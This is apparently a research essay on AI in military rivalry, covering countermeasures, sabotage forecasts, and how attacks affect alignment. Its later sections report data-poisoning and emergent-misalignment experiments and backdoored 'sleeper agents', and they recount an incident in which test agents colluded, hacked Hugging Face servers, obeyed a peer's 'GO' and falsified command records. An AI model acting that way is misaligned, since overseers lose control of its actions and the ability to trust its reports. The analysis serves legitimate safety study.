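Geist's argument is most convincing for missiles, vehicles and troops, where the side hiding them controls much of what the enemy sees. It is less helpful to a state that wants to attack a model in a rival's data centre, because the model's owner has better information than the attacker and can test defences in private.

Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who fear that superintelligence could make a disarming strike possible. The two sides disagree mainly about how far intelligence can make up for bad information. Nobody can yet test this on a superintelligent system, but even a very intelligent analyst can't recover information that no sensor has collected.

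### A leader that speeds up its own research

A leader might also escape countermeasures by changing its AI faster than opponents can study it. The best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November 2026, drew on internal company data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

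*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Estimates of the current pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

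To see why speed matters, suppose a follower needs six months to develop a countermeasure to each new model, and the countermeasure works until the leader replaces that model. War could start at any time. With the same strengths as before (100 for the leader, 50 for the follower and 20 to spend), the countermeasure has to remove more of the leader's strength as replacements become more frequent:

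| Leader replaces its model every | Share of the time the countermeasure works | Share of the leader's strength it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 75% | 36% |
| 12 months | 50% | 48% |
| 8 months | 25% | 73% |
| 6 months | 0% | No countermeasure is good enough |

This countermeasure would be worthless if the leader doubled its pace from one model a year to two. The follower does better by building its own AI when a countermeasure has less than about a 12 percent chance of working, even if success would disable all of the leader's AI.

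But new models often keep old weaknesses, as the ring attacks on Go programs showed. METR measured how well models perform well-defined tasks, not how well they withstand attacks. A military also has to test and install each new model, so its weapons may change much more slowly than Anthropic's research. A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link will keep working however often the leader updates the model at the other end. Faster research is a greater threat to countermeasures that exploit the details of one model than to those that exploit radio, geography or secrecy.

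### The falling price of matching

Following closely behind the frontier has become cheaper, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, discussed the practice on the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. He estimated that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and that the lead would be closer to 18 months without distillation. His counterpart at OpenAI, Sasha Baker, put the existing lead at around six months on the same podcast. She added that China has very talented researchers and would have capable models even without distillation. Both have an interest in drawing attention to distillation because their companies lose business to cheaper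 copies.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are even cheaper to obtain. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days an open model takes to match a closed model's score. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60 percent of the price. These comparisons cover only released models, so open models are probably further behind the best models inside American laboratories.

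A lag in months can hide a growing difference in ability. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months, and the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The leader can therefore handle tasks longer by a factor of:

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the factor would rise to about 3, so a follower's disadvantage could grow even if it stayed the same number of months behind.

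In the contest model, cheaper capability makes countering less attractive. If the price halves, a follower at strength 50 can add 40 units instead of 20, and a countermeasure has to remove 44 percent of the leader's strength, instead of 29, to do as much good. But Chhabra said that distillation "doesn't take you right up to the frontier", so the price probably rises steeply as the follower catches up. Suppose capability costs half the normal price for a follower at strength 20 and four times the normal price for one at 90. The weaker follower should build unless it can remove 67 percent of the leader's strength, while the stronger one should switch to countering if it can remove just 5 percent. A state well behind should therefore usually copy first, and put more into countermeasures as copying stops working.

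Copying also has drawbacks. A state still needs chips to run the model for everyone who uses it. As Chhabra puts it, "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." He thinks China might now be in the lead if the United States had not restricted exports of chips and chip-making equipment. A state that relies on an open-weight model also gives its enemies an exact copy to practise attacking, the same advantage that Wang and colleagues had against KataGo. Further training on secret data would change the model, but attacks that work on the public version might still work on the private one, so the state would have to spend some of the money it saved on finding them before its enemies did.

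## How should forecasts of AI's effects allow for countermeasures?

A forecaster can predict what an AI system will be able to do or what it will achieve against an opponent, and the two can move in opposite directions. For example, a model may get better every year at recognizing tanks in drone video while drones destroy fewer tanks, because the enemy has built better decoys. Forecasters have plenty of data on ability and very little on such results, so they may be tempted to treat a prediction of ability as a prediction of results.

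### Tests without an opponent

Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of problems that nobody changes to make the model fail. Scores on them can rise extremely fast. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. *ARC-AGI-3* reported that people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

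Astra's perfect score came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and on the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent. The setup therefore changed the score by about 30 points, even though nobody was trying to make the model fail. Neither score measures how well Astra would work if an enemy planted false reports in the material it reads or cut its connection.

Branko Ruzic makes the same complaint about weapons in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), an article for the US Army War College. He argues that laboratory measures correlate poorly with combat results once an enemy uses countermeasures that the laboratory can't reproduce. He gives examples rather than a measured correlation, but the record of the GPS-guided shell Excalibur in Ukraine is consistent with his claim. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds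 that an AI model is especially likely to face situations in war that are unlike those in its training and tests.

### The surviving share

A simple correction is to multiply a system's test result by the share of its performance that survives countermeasures:

effective capability = tested capability × surviving share

Suppose one model scores 90 in tests but keeps only 40 percent of its performance under attack, while another scores 60 and keeps 80 percent. Their effective capabilities are 36 and 48, so the model with the lower test score is more useful in the field.

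Excalibur's record gives an idea of how fast the surviving share can fall. Its hit rate went from 55 percent in January 2023 to 6 percent in August. If January is the starting point, the surviving share in August was 6/55, or 11 percent. If the decline was exponential, the hit rate halved every:

half-life = 7 months × ln 2 / ln(55/6) ≈ 2.2 months

Russia was already jamming some signals in January, so that month's hit rate reflects countermeasures too. If the shell would have hit 90 percent of its targets without countermeasures, the surviving share of that hit rate was 61 percent in January and 7 percent in August. The half-life would still be 2.2 months, because it depends only on the ratio between the January and August hit rates.

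The August figure is less reliable, because observers did not see many of the later shots. The half-life was 3.2 months if the true hit rate was 12 percent, and 1.7 months if it was 3 percent. An average for the whole front also hides local differences. The Kyiv Post quotes an artillery commander in the Donetsk region whose unit gave up on Excalibur in early 2023, when the average hit rate was still high. For that unit, the surviving share was probably already close to zero.

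### Why one decay curve misleads

JDAM, the guided-bomb kit that Ukraine first used in February 2023, hit more than 60 percent of its targets for much of the year, with an improved version arriving in May. An exponential curve does not account for such improvements, so a forecaster who applied Excalibur's half-life to JDAM would have expected it to keep 21 percent of its accuracy by July and 4 percent by December.

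A better forecast estimates how long the opponent takes to find a countermeasure (T), what fraction of performance the countermeasure removes (D), and how long a repair takes (R). If each repair restores the system completely and the opponent then has to start again, the average over a full cycle is:

average surviving share = 1 − D × R / (T + R)

Daniel Patt's estimate that a new weapon in Ukraine has about two weeks at its peak is a reasonable value for T. The other numbers in this table are illustrative:

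| Time to repair | Average surviving share if the countermeasure removes 30% | If it removes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 90% | 73% |
| 4 weeks | 80% | 47% |
| 13 weeks | 74% | 31% |
| 52 weeks | 71% | 23% |

Repair time matters a great deal for a system that loses most of its performance, and much less for one that loses a little. Most of the damage from a slow repair comes early, so cutting the repair time from a year to three months helps less than cutting it from three months to one month.

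A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the repair will be in software or hardware. Ruzic reports that German companies send software updates directly to their systems in Ukraine based on combat experience, and that the makers of the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, respond to problems within weeks. By contrast, he says, Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. Hardware repairs are slower but can do more than restore the old performance. According to the Kyiv Post, the United States planned to give Ukraine JDAM guided bombs with an added seeker that homes in on GPS jammers, so that operators would risk being bombed when they switched on a jammer.

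An AI can't always be repaired quickly or completely, even though it is software. KataGo's developer could retrain the program without building anything, yet new ring attacks kept beating it. A model's owner may also need months to discover that anything is wrong, and R should include that time.

Ruzic wants the Pentagon to judge systems by their average time between improvements in the field and by cost per effect, meaning what it costs to achieve one result, such as a destroyed vehicle. Cost per effect already includes the damage done by countermeasures:

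cost per effect = price of one attempt / (tested success rate × surviving share)

If countermeasures halve the share of weapons that get through, the cost per hit doubles. A Lancet drone costs $30,000 to $35,000, and Russia claims that 77.7 percent hit their targets, which would put the cost per hit at about $39,000 to $45,000. Ruzic acknowledges that outsiders can't properly check how often Lancets fail, and Russia has a reason to exaggerate, so the real cost per hit is probably higher.

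### Two forecasts from the 1930s

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". This was a reasonable view then, because fighters needed early warning to reach a bomber in time, and Britain had no reliable way to detect one at long range.

In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins showed that a bomber reflected enough of a BBC radio signal to be detected. By the summer of 1940 Britain had a chain of coastal radar stations and a system for directing fighters to the raids the stations detected. Many German bombers still reached their targets, but Germany lost so many aircraft by day that it turned mainly to night bombing. Baldwin was wrong to say "always" because he treated the lack of a countermeasure as permanent.

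He also counted the bombers that get through on a single raid, when he should have counted losses over the whole campaign. If a force loses 5 percent of its bombers on every raid, 95 percent get through each time, but after 30 raids without replacements only 21 percent of the original force is left (0.95³⁰). A countermeasure can therefore defeat a bombing campaign without stopping most of the bombers on any one raid.

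The British Admiralty made the opposite mistake in 1937, when it advised that submarines should never again be able to threaten Britain's shipping as they had in 1917. Its ships now had asdic, an early sonar that found submerged submarines by bouncing sound off their hulls. Asdic worked, but Germany's submarines began attacking at night on the surface, where asdic was much less useful, and in groups that overwhelmed a convoy's escorts. In 1942 submarines sank more than six million tons of shipping, roughly as much as in 1917. The Allies gained the upper hand only in 1943, with the help of radar that could find surfaced submarines, more aircraft, direction finding and codebreaking.

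The Admiralty had judged asdic, an early form of sonar, mainly by how well it found submerged submarines, which is like testing a defence against prompt injection on a fixed list of old attacks. A forecaster who lowers an estimate of AI's effects to allow for countermeasures should therefore also allow for those countermeasures becoming less effective. If a decoy fools 90 percent of targeting models in a trial, it will probably work less well against the enemy's next model.

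### How *AI 2027* treats theft and sabotage

*AI 2027* (2025) is a widely read scenario about the arrival of superintelligence from the AI Futures Project, which is led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. It gives numerical estimates for sabotage. In the scenario, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the best model of the fictional American company OpenBrain, in February 2027. The US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, but they do no serious immediate damage. By then China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing to a site cut off from outside networks.

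A supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates how much each country's sabotage would slow the other's AI research:

| Date | American sabotage slows China by | Chinese sabotage slows the United States by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| December 2026 | 2% | 1% |
| April 2027 | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 40% | 5% |

In the scenario, sabotage reduces the surviving share of China's research speed to 60 percent by the end of 2027. AI by then makes research 200 times faster in China and 1,000 times faster in the United States. Without sabotage these figures would be about 333 and 1,053, so sabotage increases the American advantage in speed from 3.2 times to 5 times. This effect is large, but the United States would be well ahead without it.

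The estimates have little data behind them. Dean relies partly on a poll of about ten people at a security workshop in January 2025. They estimated that American AI would have to handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as Chinese AI could for sabotage to add a month to the American lead within three months. In the scenario, the United States has a 50-fold advantage by December 2027. There is also an inconsistency between the table and one of Dean's worked examples, in which Chinese sabotage cuts the American speed-up in August 2027 from 27.78 to 25. That is a loss of 10 percent, but the figure in the table is 3 percent.

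A more basic problem is that Dean makes success at sabotage depend mostly on having the better AI. This is plausible for cyberattacks, but it assumes the leader in capability will also lead in countermeasures, which supporters of the substitution claim dispute. The forecast needs a separate estimate for attacks that don't require better AI, such as Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres or sabotage by an employee. Dean also tentatively expects both countries to approach a point in 2028 where defence has the advantage. If so, the 40 percent slowdown might be a peak rather than the start of a trend.

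### What the authors have updated since

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. If sabotage were delayed in the same proportion, the 40 percent slowdown would arrive around May 2029 instead of December 2027. But sabotage also depends on politics and security, which need not slow down when AI progress does.

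Lifland and Kokotajlo plan to watch how much AI speeds up research, AI companies' revenues and valuations, the length of coding tasks that models can complete, and other benchmarks. None of these measures would reveal a theft or an act of sabotage. The AI Futures Project also ran a forecasting survey for 2026, which covered benchmarks, revenue, research speed and public opinion. Leaving sabotage out made some sense while Dean expected it to have almost no effect, but it will make less sense in 2027, when the effect is due to grow quickly in the scenario and forecasters will have no earlier measurements for comparison.

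The group's members still take theft seriously. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (Veld, 2026), a later scenario on the group's blog, China again steals Agent-2. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, makes sabotage part of a treaty. The United States and China would slow AI development together and build new data centres that the other side could disable, either through a remote kill switch or because the buildings stood in a third country.

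Kokotajlo explained the reasoning in July on the podcast 80,000 Hours, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He said that beliefs about secret AI projects have to be consistent with beliefs about the speed of AI progress. Someone who thinks a small hidden cluster of chips could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the largest open projects, with far more chips, to get there in months. Hidden clusters should be less of a worry to anyone who thinks progress depends heavily on chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of *AI 2027*, reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade.

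Predictions about countermeasures should also be consistent with the rest of a forecast. If better algorithms will soon make large data centres unnecessary, destroying those centres will not reliably hold a rival back.

### Where the correction does not apply

The correction for countermeasures depends on whether someone gains by making the system fail. Many uses of AI have no such opponent. Nobody jams a model that predicts the weather or reads X-rays, so its surviving share is close to 100 percent, although an X-ray model may still perform worse in a hospital than in a test. Other civilian uses do have opponents. Fraudsters adapt to a bank's fraud detector, and spammers adapt to email filters.

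Forecasts of research inside a laboratory also need a different correction. If an AI system proves a theorem or finds a better way to train models, rivals can't undo the discovery by jamming, though they can steal it or use sabotage to slow down the next one. For now, Dean's 1 or 2 percent is a much better starting point for these forecasts than Excalibur's 2.2-month half-life, especially while AI is speeding up AI research.

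Correcting a forecast for countermeasures could make it dangerously optimistic about the risk that people lose control of AI. CNAS points out that a model can learn the wrong objective in ordinary training, without any adversary, and that greater capability can then make the outcome worse. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. No rival state caused this. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the incident was a more egregious example of misalignment than anything *AI 2027* had described for 2026.

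Forecasts of accidental harm need similar care. When jamming makes a shell miss its target, the shell still lands somewhere, so a countermeasure can reduce a weapon's military value without making it less dangerous to civilians.

### Indicators and questions to score

The most useful evidence would be two results for the same system, one from an ordinary test and one against an opponent who adapts. Dividing the second by the first gives a direct estimate of the surviving share. Ukraine could supply some of this evidence for weapons through its "Test in Ukraine" programme, which since July 2025 has invited foreign manufacturers to try their systems in combat. Forecasters can also record the dates of a system's first use, the first reported countermeasure and the first repair. If troops stop using a system that still does well in tests, as happened with Excalibur, its surviving share has probably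 collapsed.

Forecasters learn more from these indicators if they commit to predictions in advance. Each question needs a deadline, a threshold and a way to settle it:

| Question | Who could settle it | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Will Ukraine shoot down less than 70% of Russia's jet-powered drones in any month before July 2027? | Ukraine's armed forces | How much a countermeasure removes |
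| Will Russia use a Kometa antenna with more than 32 elements before 2028? | Militarnyi or Ukrainian intelligence | Time to the next hardware repair |
| Will an adaptive attack beat the prompt-injection defence CaMeL in more than half of attempts before 2028? | Published research that describes the test | How long a software defence lasts |
| Will DARPA's SABER team report halving a battlefield AI's success rate before 2029? | DARPA | How much an attack on a model removes |
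| Will the US government accuse a foreign state of stealing an unreleased model's weights before 2028? | An official statement | The risk of theft |
| Will a leading AI company say that sabotage delayed a training run by at least a month before 2028? | A company statement | The effect of sabotage on research |

A common way to score the answers is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, where yes is 1 and no is 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 10 percent chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. The score on one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so it is better to ask the same question about many systems.

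Secrecy makes the questions about theft and sabotage harder to interpret. In Dean's poll, participants put the chance that the US government would discover a theft of model weights within a month at only 47 percent. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a theft before 2028, a 50 percent chance that the government would discover it by then, and a 50 percent chance that it would announce the discovery. The chance of a public accusation is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent. If there has been no accusation by 2028, the forecaster should lower the estimated chance of a theft only slightly, from 40 to 33 percent.

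## What happens to AI alignment when adversaries attack the system?

An attack can make an AI system less useful without making it less dangerous. It can also change which objectives the system pursues, or cut off the people who would have noticed a problem. These failures look alike from the outside but need different remedies.

### Unreliable, compromised or misaligned

An unreliable system has the right objective but makes mistakes. In 1991, a software timing error stopped an American Patriot missile battery from intercepting a Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers. CNAS distinguishes this kind of failure from compromise, where an adversary has interfered with the system, and from misalignment, where the system has learned to pursue something its developers didn't intend.

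CNAS's example of misalignment without any adversary is a program that learned to reach a coin in a video game. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, and when researchers moved it, the program still went to the right-hand end. Until then, the goals "go right" and "get the coin" had produced the same behaviour, so no test on the original levels could have distinguished them.

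If a targeting system has learned to choose the wrong targets, making it more capable will make it better at finding them, even though greater capability usually makes a system more reliable. Reinstalling a clean copy fixes tampered weights, but a model that was misaligned from the start has no clean copy to reinstall.

A compromised model can still look just like a misaligned one, because both may do well in tests and then fail in a situation the tests left out. The moved coin worked much like the trigger of a backdoor, although nobody had planted one. CNAS notes that many methods can detect and repair both problems. But an owner who sees only the bad behaviour may blame an enemy for its own mistake in training the model, or miss a real attack.

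An attack on an AI system may also have the same consequences as misalignment. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns in *AI Decision Support Systems* that compromise, bad data and misalignment can each lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation, even when a human formally makes the decision. The US military used AI to help plan its operations in the Iran war, where it struck more than 13,000 targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

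CNAS expects hidden misalignment to surface more often in war, because war is full of deception and sudden change and the enemy is trying to disrupt the system. A decoy can expose misalignment without altering a model's objective, simply by creating a situation in which the learned objective and the intended one differ, as moving the coin did. CNAS's expectation is plausible, but it acknowledges that little research has examined whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave.

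### Bad training data can change behaviour elsewhere

The poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues planted only simple behaviours, but other experiments suggest that bad data can have much broader effects on a model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

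Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Good advice in the same fields had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, which makes harmful training data harder to catch by reading it.

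The team also used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, without giving it any examples to copy. This caused broad misalignment too. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so the team suspects that training strengthens something already in the model. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o and called it a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

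The size of the effect varies widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers 26.8 percent of the time after training on bad medical advice, 34.5 percent after bad financial advice and 27.3 percent after bad sports advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised the rate for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, from zero to 40.7 percent. The rates depend partly on the questions asked, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

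Misalignment also depends on which bad examples a model is trained on. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5 percent of the bad data produced misalignment rates of up to 60 percent, while a different 5 percent produced only 20 percent. A poisoner with a copy of the target model might therefore do more damage with fewer examples.

### Repairs that only hide the problem

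Wang and his co-authors at OpenAI found that about 200 good examples were enough to remove misalignment from the test results of a model trained on insecure code. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that a model can pass such tests and still misbehave when a question resembles the bad training data. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models answered ordinary questions well but still gave some bad answers when the prompt contained hints of programming.

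Mixing good data with the bad from the start had a similar result. In this experiment the questions were the same each time, but in some runs the researchers told the model to format its answer as a piece of text in Python, a programming language:

| Share of insecure code in the training data | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary format | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
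| 90% | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. When they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned. The model had learned fishing as a trigger from what the bad examples had in common, though nobody had designed it as one, so a tester could easily mistake an accident in the data for a deliberate backdoor.

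Another precaution is inoculation prompting, in which developers add a statement to the bad examples that presents the behaviour as acceptable. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, on examples of cheating with such a statement attached. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, misalignment stayed between 3.2 and 5.9 percent, whatever the share of bad examples. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that statements resembling the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment, even when they had the opposite meaning. An attacker would also have no reason to take this precaution.

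These experiments are very different from a wartime attack. The researchers controlled the whole fine-tuning set, whereas an enemy might get only a few documents into it. Dubiński and colleagues found some misalignment with as little as 5 percent insecure code, but that would be 50,000 examples in a set of a million. If broad misalignment needed roughly the same number of documents however large the training set, as the simple backdoors planted by Souly and colleagues did, poisoning would be much easier than the percentages suggest, but these experiments don't show whether that is the case.

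The strongest effects also come from artificial data. When Wang et al. trained models on bad answers written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training on real programming tasks where the model could cheat did not cause broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight.

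### Could sabotage leave a rival with a dangerous model?

If bad data can change a model's conduct this broadly, a state that sabotages a rival's training might leave it with a dangerous model instead of a weak one. That would be a serious problem for MAIM, which treats sabotage as a way to prevent dangerous AI. This risk is an inference from laboratory experiments, and no actual case is publicly known.

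The inference holds only if sabotage changes the model's objectives, rather than just making it worse at everything. Corrupted calculations like those fast16 produced would probably just result in a poor model, which the developer would discard. Training data poisoned with examples of bad conduct is more likely to change the model's objectives.

The fault then has to survive the developer's tests. Conditional misalignment makes this more plausible, as does an Anthropic experiment that CNAS describes. Researchers deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor. Standard safety tests failed to detect the hidden behaviour, and it persisted through safety training, including training against hostile inputs.

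The finished model must also be capable enough, and widely enough used, to harm people outside the rival state. CNAS warns that a misaligned model that helps build its successors could bias their training data, plant backdoors in them or overlook their faults. A rival might also publish the weights, and people in the saboteur's own country could end up using the model.

Even then, sabotage might reduce the overall danger if it usually stopped the project. Let r be the chance that the rival's model would have been dangerously misaligned anyway, s the chance that sabotage stops the project, and Δ the amount by which sabotage raises the risk of misalignment if the project continues. Sabotage makes a dangerous model more likely when:

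(1 − s) × (r + Δ) > r, or Δ > r × s / (1 − s)

Suppose r, the risk of misalignment without sabotage, is 10 percent. If sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping the project, it would have to add more than 40 percentage points to that risk to do more harm than good. If the chance of stopping the project is only 20 percent, the threshold falls to 2.5 points. Sabotage that only delays a project, as Stuxnet did, has almost no chance of stopping it, so any added risk of misalignment increases the danger unless the developer uses the extra time to find the fault.

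The inference is therefore most convincing for poisoning that the developer doesn't discover. It hardly applies to cutting a data centre's power, which doesn't change the training data. It also weakens Major Conti's case for secretly poisoning rivals' military AI, because the narrow triggers he relies on might not stay narrow. The fish recipes, for example, led to bad answers to questions about boredom and making money.

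### When jamming removes the supervisor

Jamming doesn't change a model's objectives, but it can stop a person from correcting the model's mistakes or calling off a strike, as it did over Kyiv. If Daniels is right that future operations will have poor connectivity, this will be a common problem.

Making a drone turn back when it loses contact is an obvious precaution, but it lets the enemy defeat the drone by jamming its signal. A military that wants its drones to keep working despite jamming has to let them continue without supervision for at least part of the flight.

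A simple model shows how jamming makes autonomy more attractive. Suppose a completed mission is worth V, an unsupervised drone makes a harmful error with probability e, and each such error costs H. If supervised drones make no such errors, and jamming cuts the link on a share j of missions, continuing without a supervisor instead of turning back gains:

average gain per mission = j × (V − e × H)

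If V is 10, e is 20 percent and H is 20, each mission that continues without supervision is worth 6. The average gain per mission is 0.6 when the adversary jams 10 percent of missions and 4.8 when it jams 80 percent. Equipment for autonomous flight that costs 2 per mission would be worth buying only in the second case, even though the drone is no safer. A commander who ignores harm to civilians would use a lower H and find autonomy even more attractive.

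Autonomy doesn't always solve the military's problem. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reports that autonomous drones from American start-ups made many errors in Ukraine and that fairly basic jamming easily foiled them. A drone that can only steer towards a marked vehicle has little scope to pursue the wrong objective, so losing the supervisor is a bigger risk with a general-purpose agent that can plan, use tools and break into computers.

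### Training models to attack

States that want to attack a rival's AI will probably train models to find flaws, break into networks and deceive other systems. The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to defend and disrupt networks, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. CNAS argues that military models will need to be able to act secretly and deceptively when authorized, without doing so otherwise.

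The insecure-code experiments suggest that this separation may be hard to maintain. In the closest comparison, a version of Betley's experiment, the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The original study found no emergent misalignment in those models, but Dubiński and colleagues later found a significant amount in GPT-4.1 when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. A legitimate purpose seems to help, though it doesn't guarantee that the behaviour stays within its intended context.

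The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of models using hacking skills without permission. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which they had to break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden code. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into this way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

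The agents already knew how to work out the hidden codes, but they believed the scoring system would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Among about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained command records that the agents had falsified, apparently in small tests. METR had to use an OpenAI model to analyse most of this material and warns that it may have missed some of that model's errors.

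METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it to cheating for rewards, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorized communication and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. During a run that contributed to the main model involved, training rewarded attempts to probe systems outside the task, and these attempts became more common. None of these causes is specific to hacking, so the incident is weak evidence that learning to attack makes a model misaligned.

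The Hugging Face breach is much stronger evidence that hacking skills make misalignment more harmful. While an agent that cheats on a mathematics test can spoil the test, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. It adds that Anthropic's and Meta's models had also hacked real systems during testing.

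The incident also shows how an enemy could exploit misalignment it hadn't caused. One agent stopped because it had no authority to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization. METR describes an agent that accidentally posted under another agent's name and unintentionally set off an action. An outside enemy that gained access to the message board might have been able to direct some of the agents, though none was giving orders there during the incident.

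OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software from its public ChatGPT service, which it had not used in the July tests. A military that runs a model on its own hardware without similar protections can't assume that the model will behave as well as the public version.

### Does resistance to attack show that a model has the right objectives?

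There is a good case that hostile pressure improves alignment. Attacks can expose faults that ordinary tests miss, as the ring attacks on KataGo did. A model that abandons its user's objectives when a stranger suggests others isn't aligned in the sense that matters in a war. OpenAI now says it is training models to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stop safely when a task is broken. If this works, it should help against both enemy messages and misaligned agents.

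An enemy may keep the faults it finds secret. Even when a fault is visible, developers don't always repair it. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't realize how significant the boards were. It is safer for developers to attack their own models, provided they act on what they find.

Robustness preserves bad objectives as well as good ones. KataGo's objective was to win at Go, as its developer intended, but it still lost to the ring attack because it misjudged the position. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had nearly the opposite problem, because they kept working around obstacles for days to achieve something OpenAI didn't want.

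Training for robustness could even make misalignment harder to remove. Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way when a user adds pressure or misleading hints to a question. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines what happens when the underlying behaviour is bad. One of its datasets has 6,000 pairs of financial questions, each with a plain version and one in which the user is eager to take risks. Both versions come with subtly risky advice, so a model that learns from these pairs will give such advice whether or not the user is eager to take risks.

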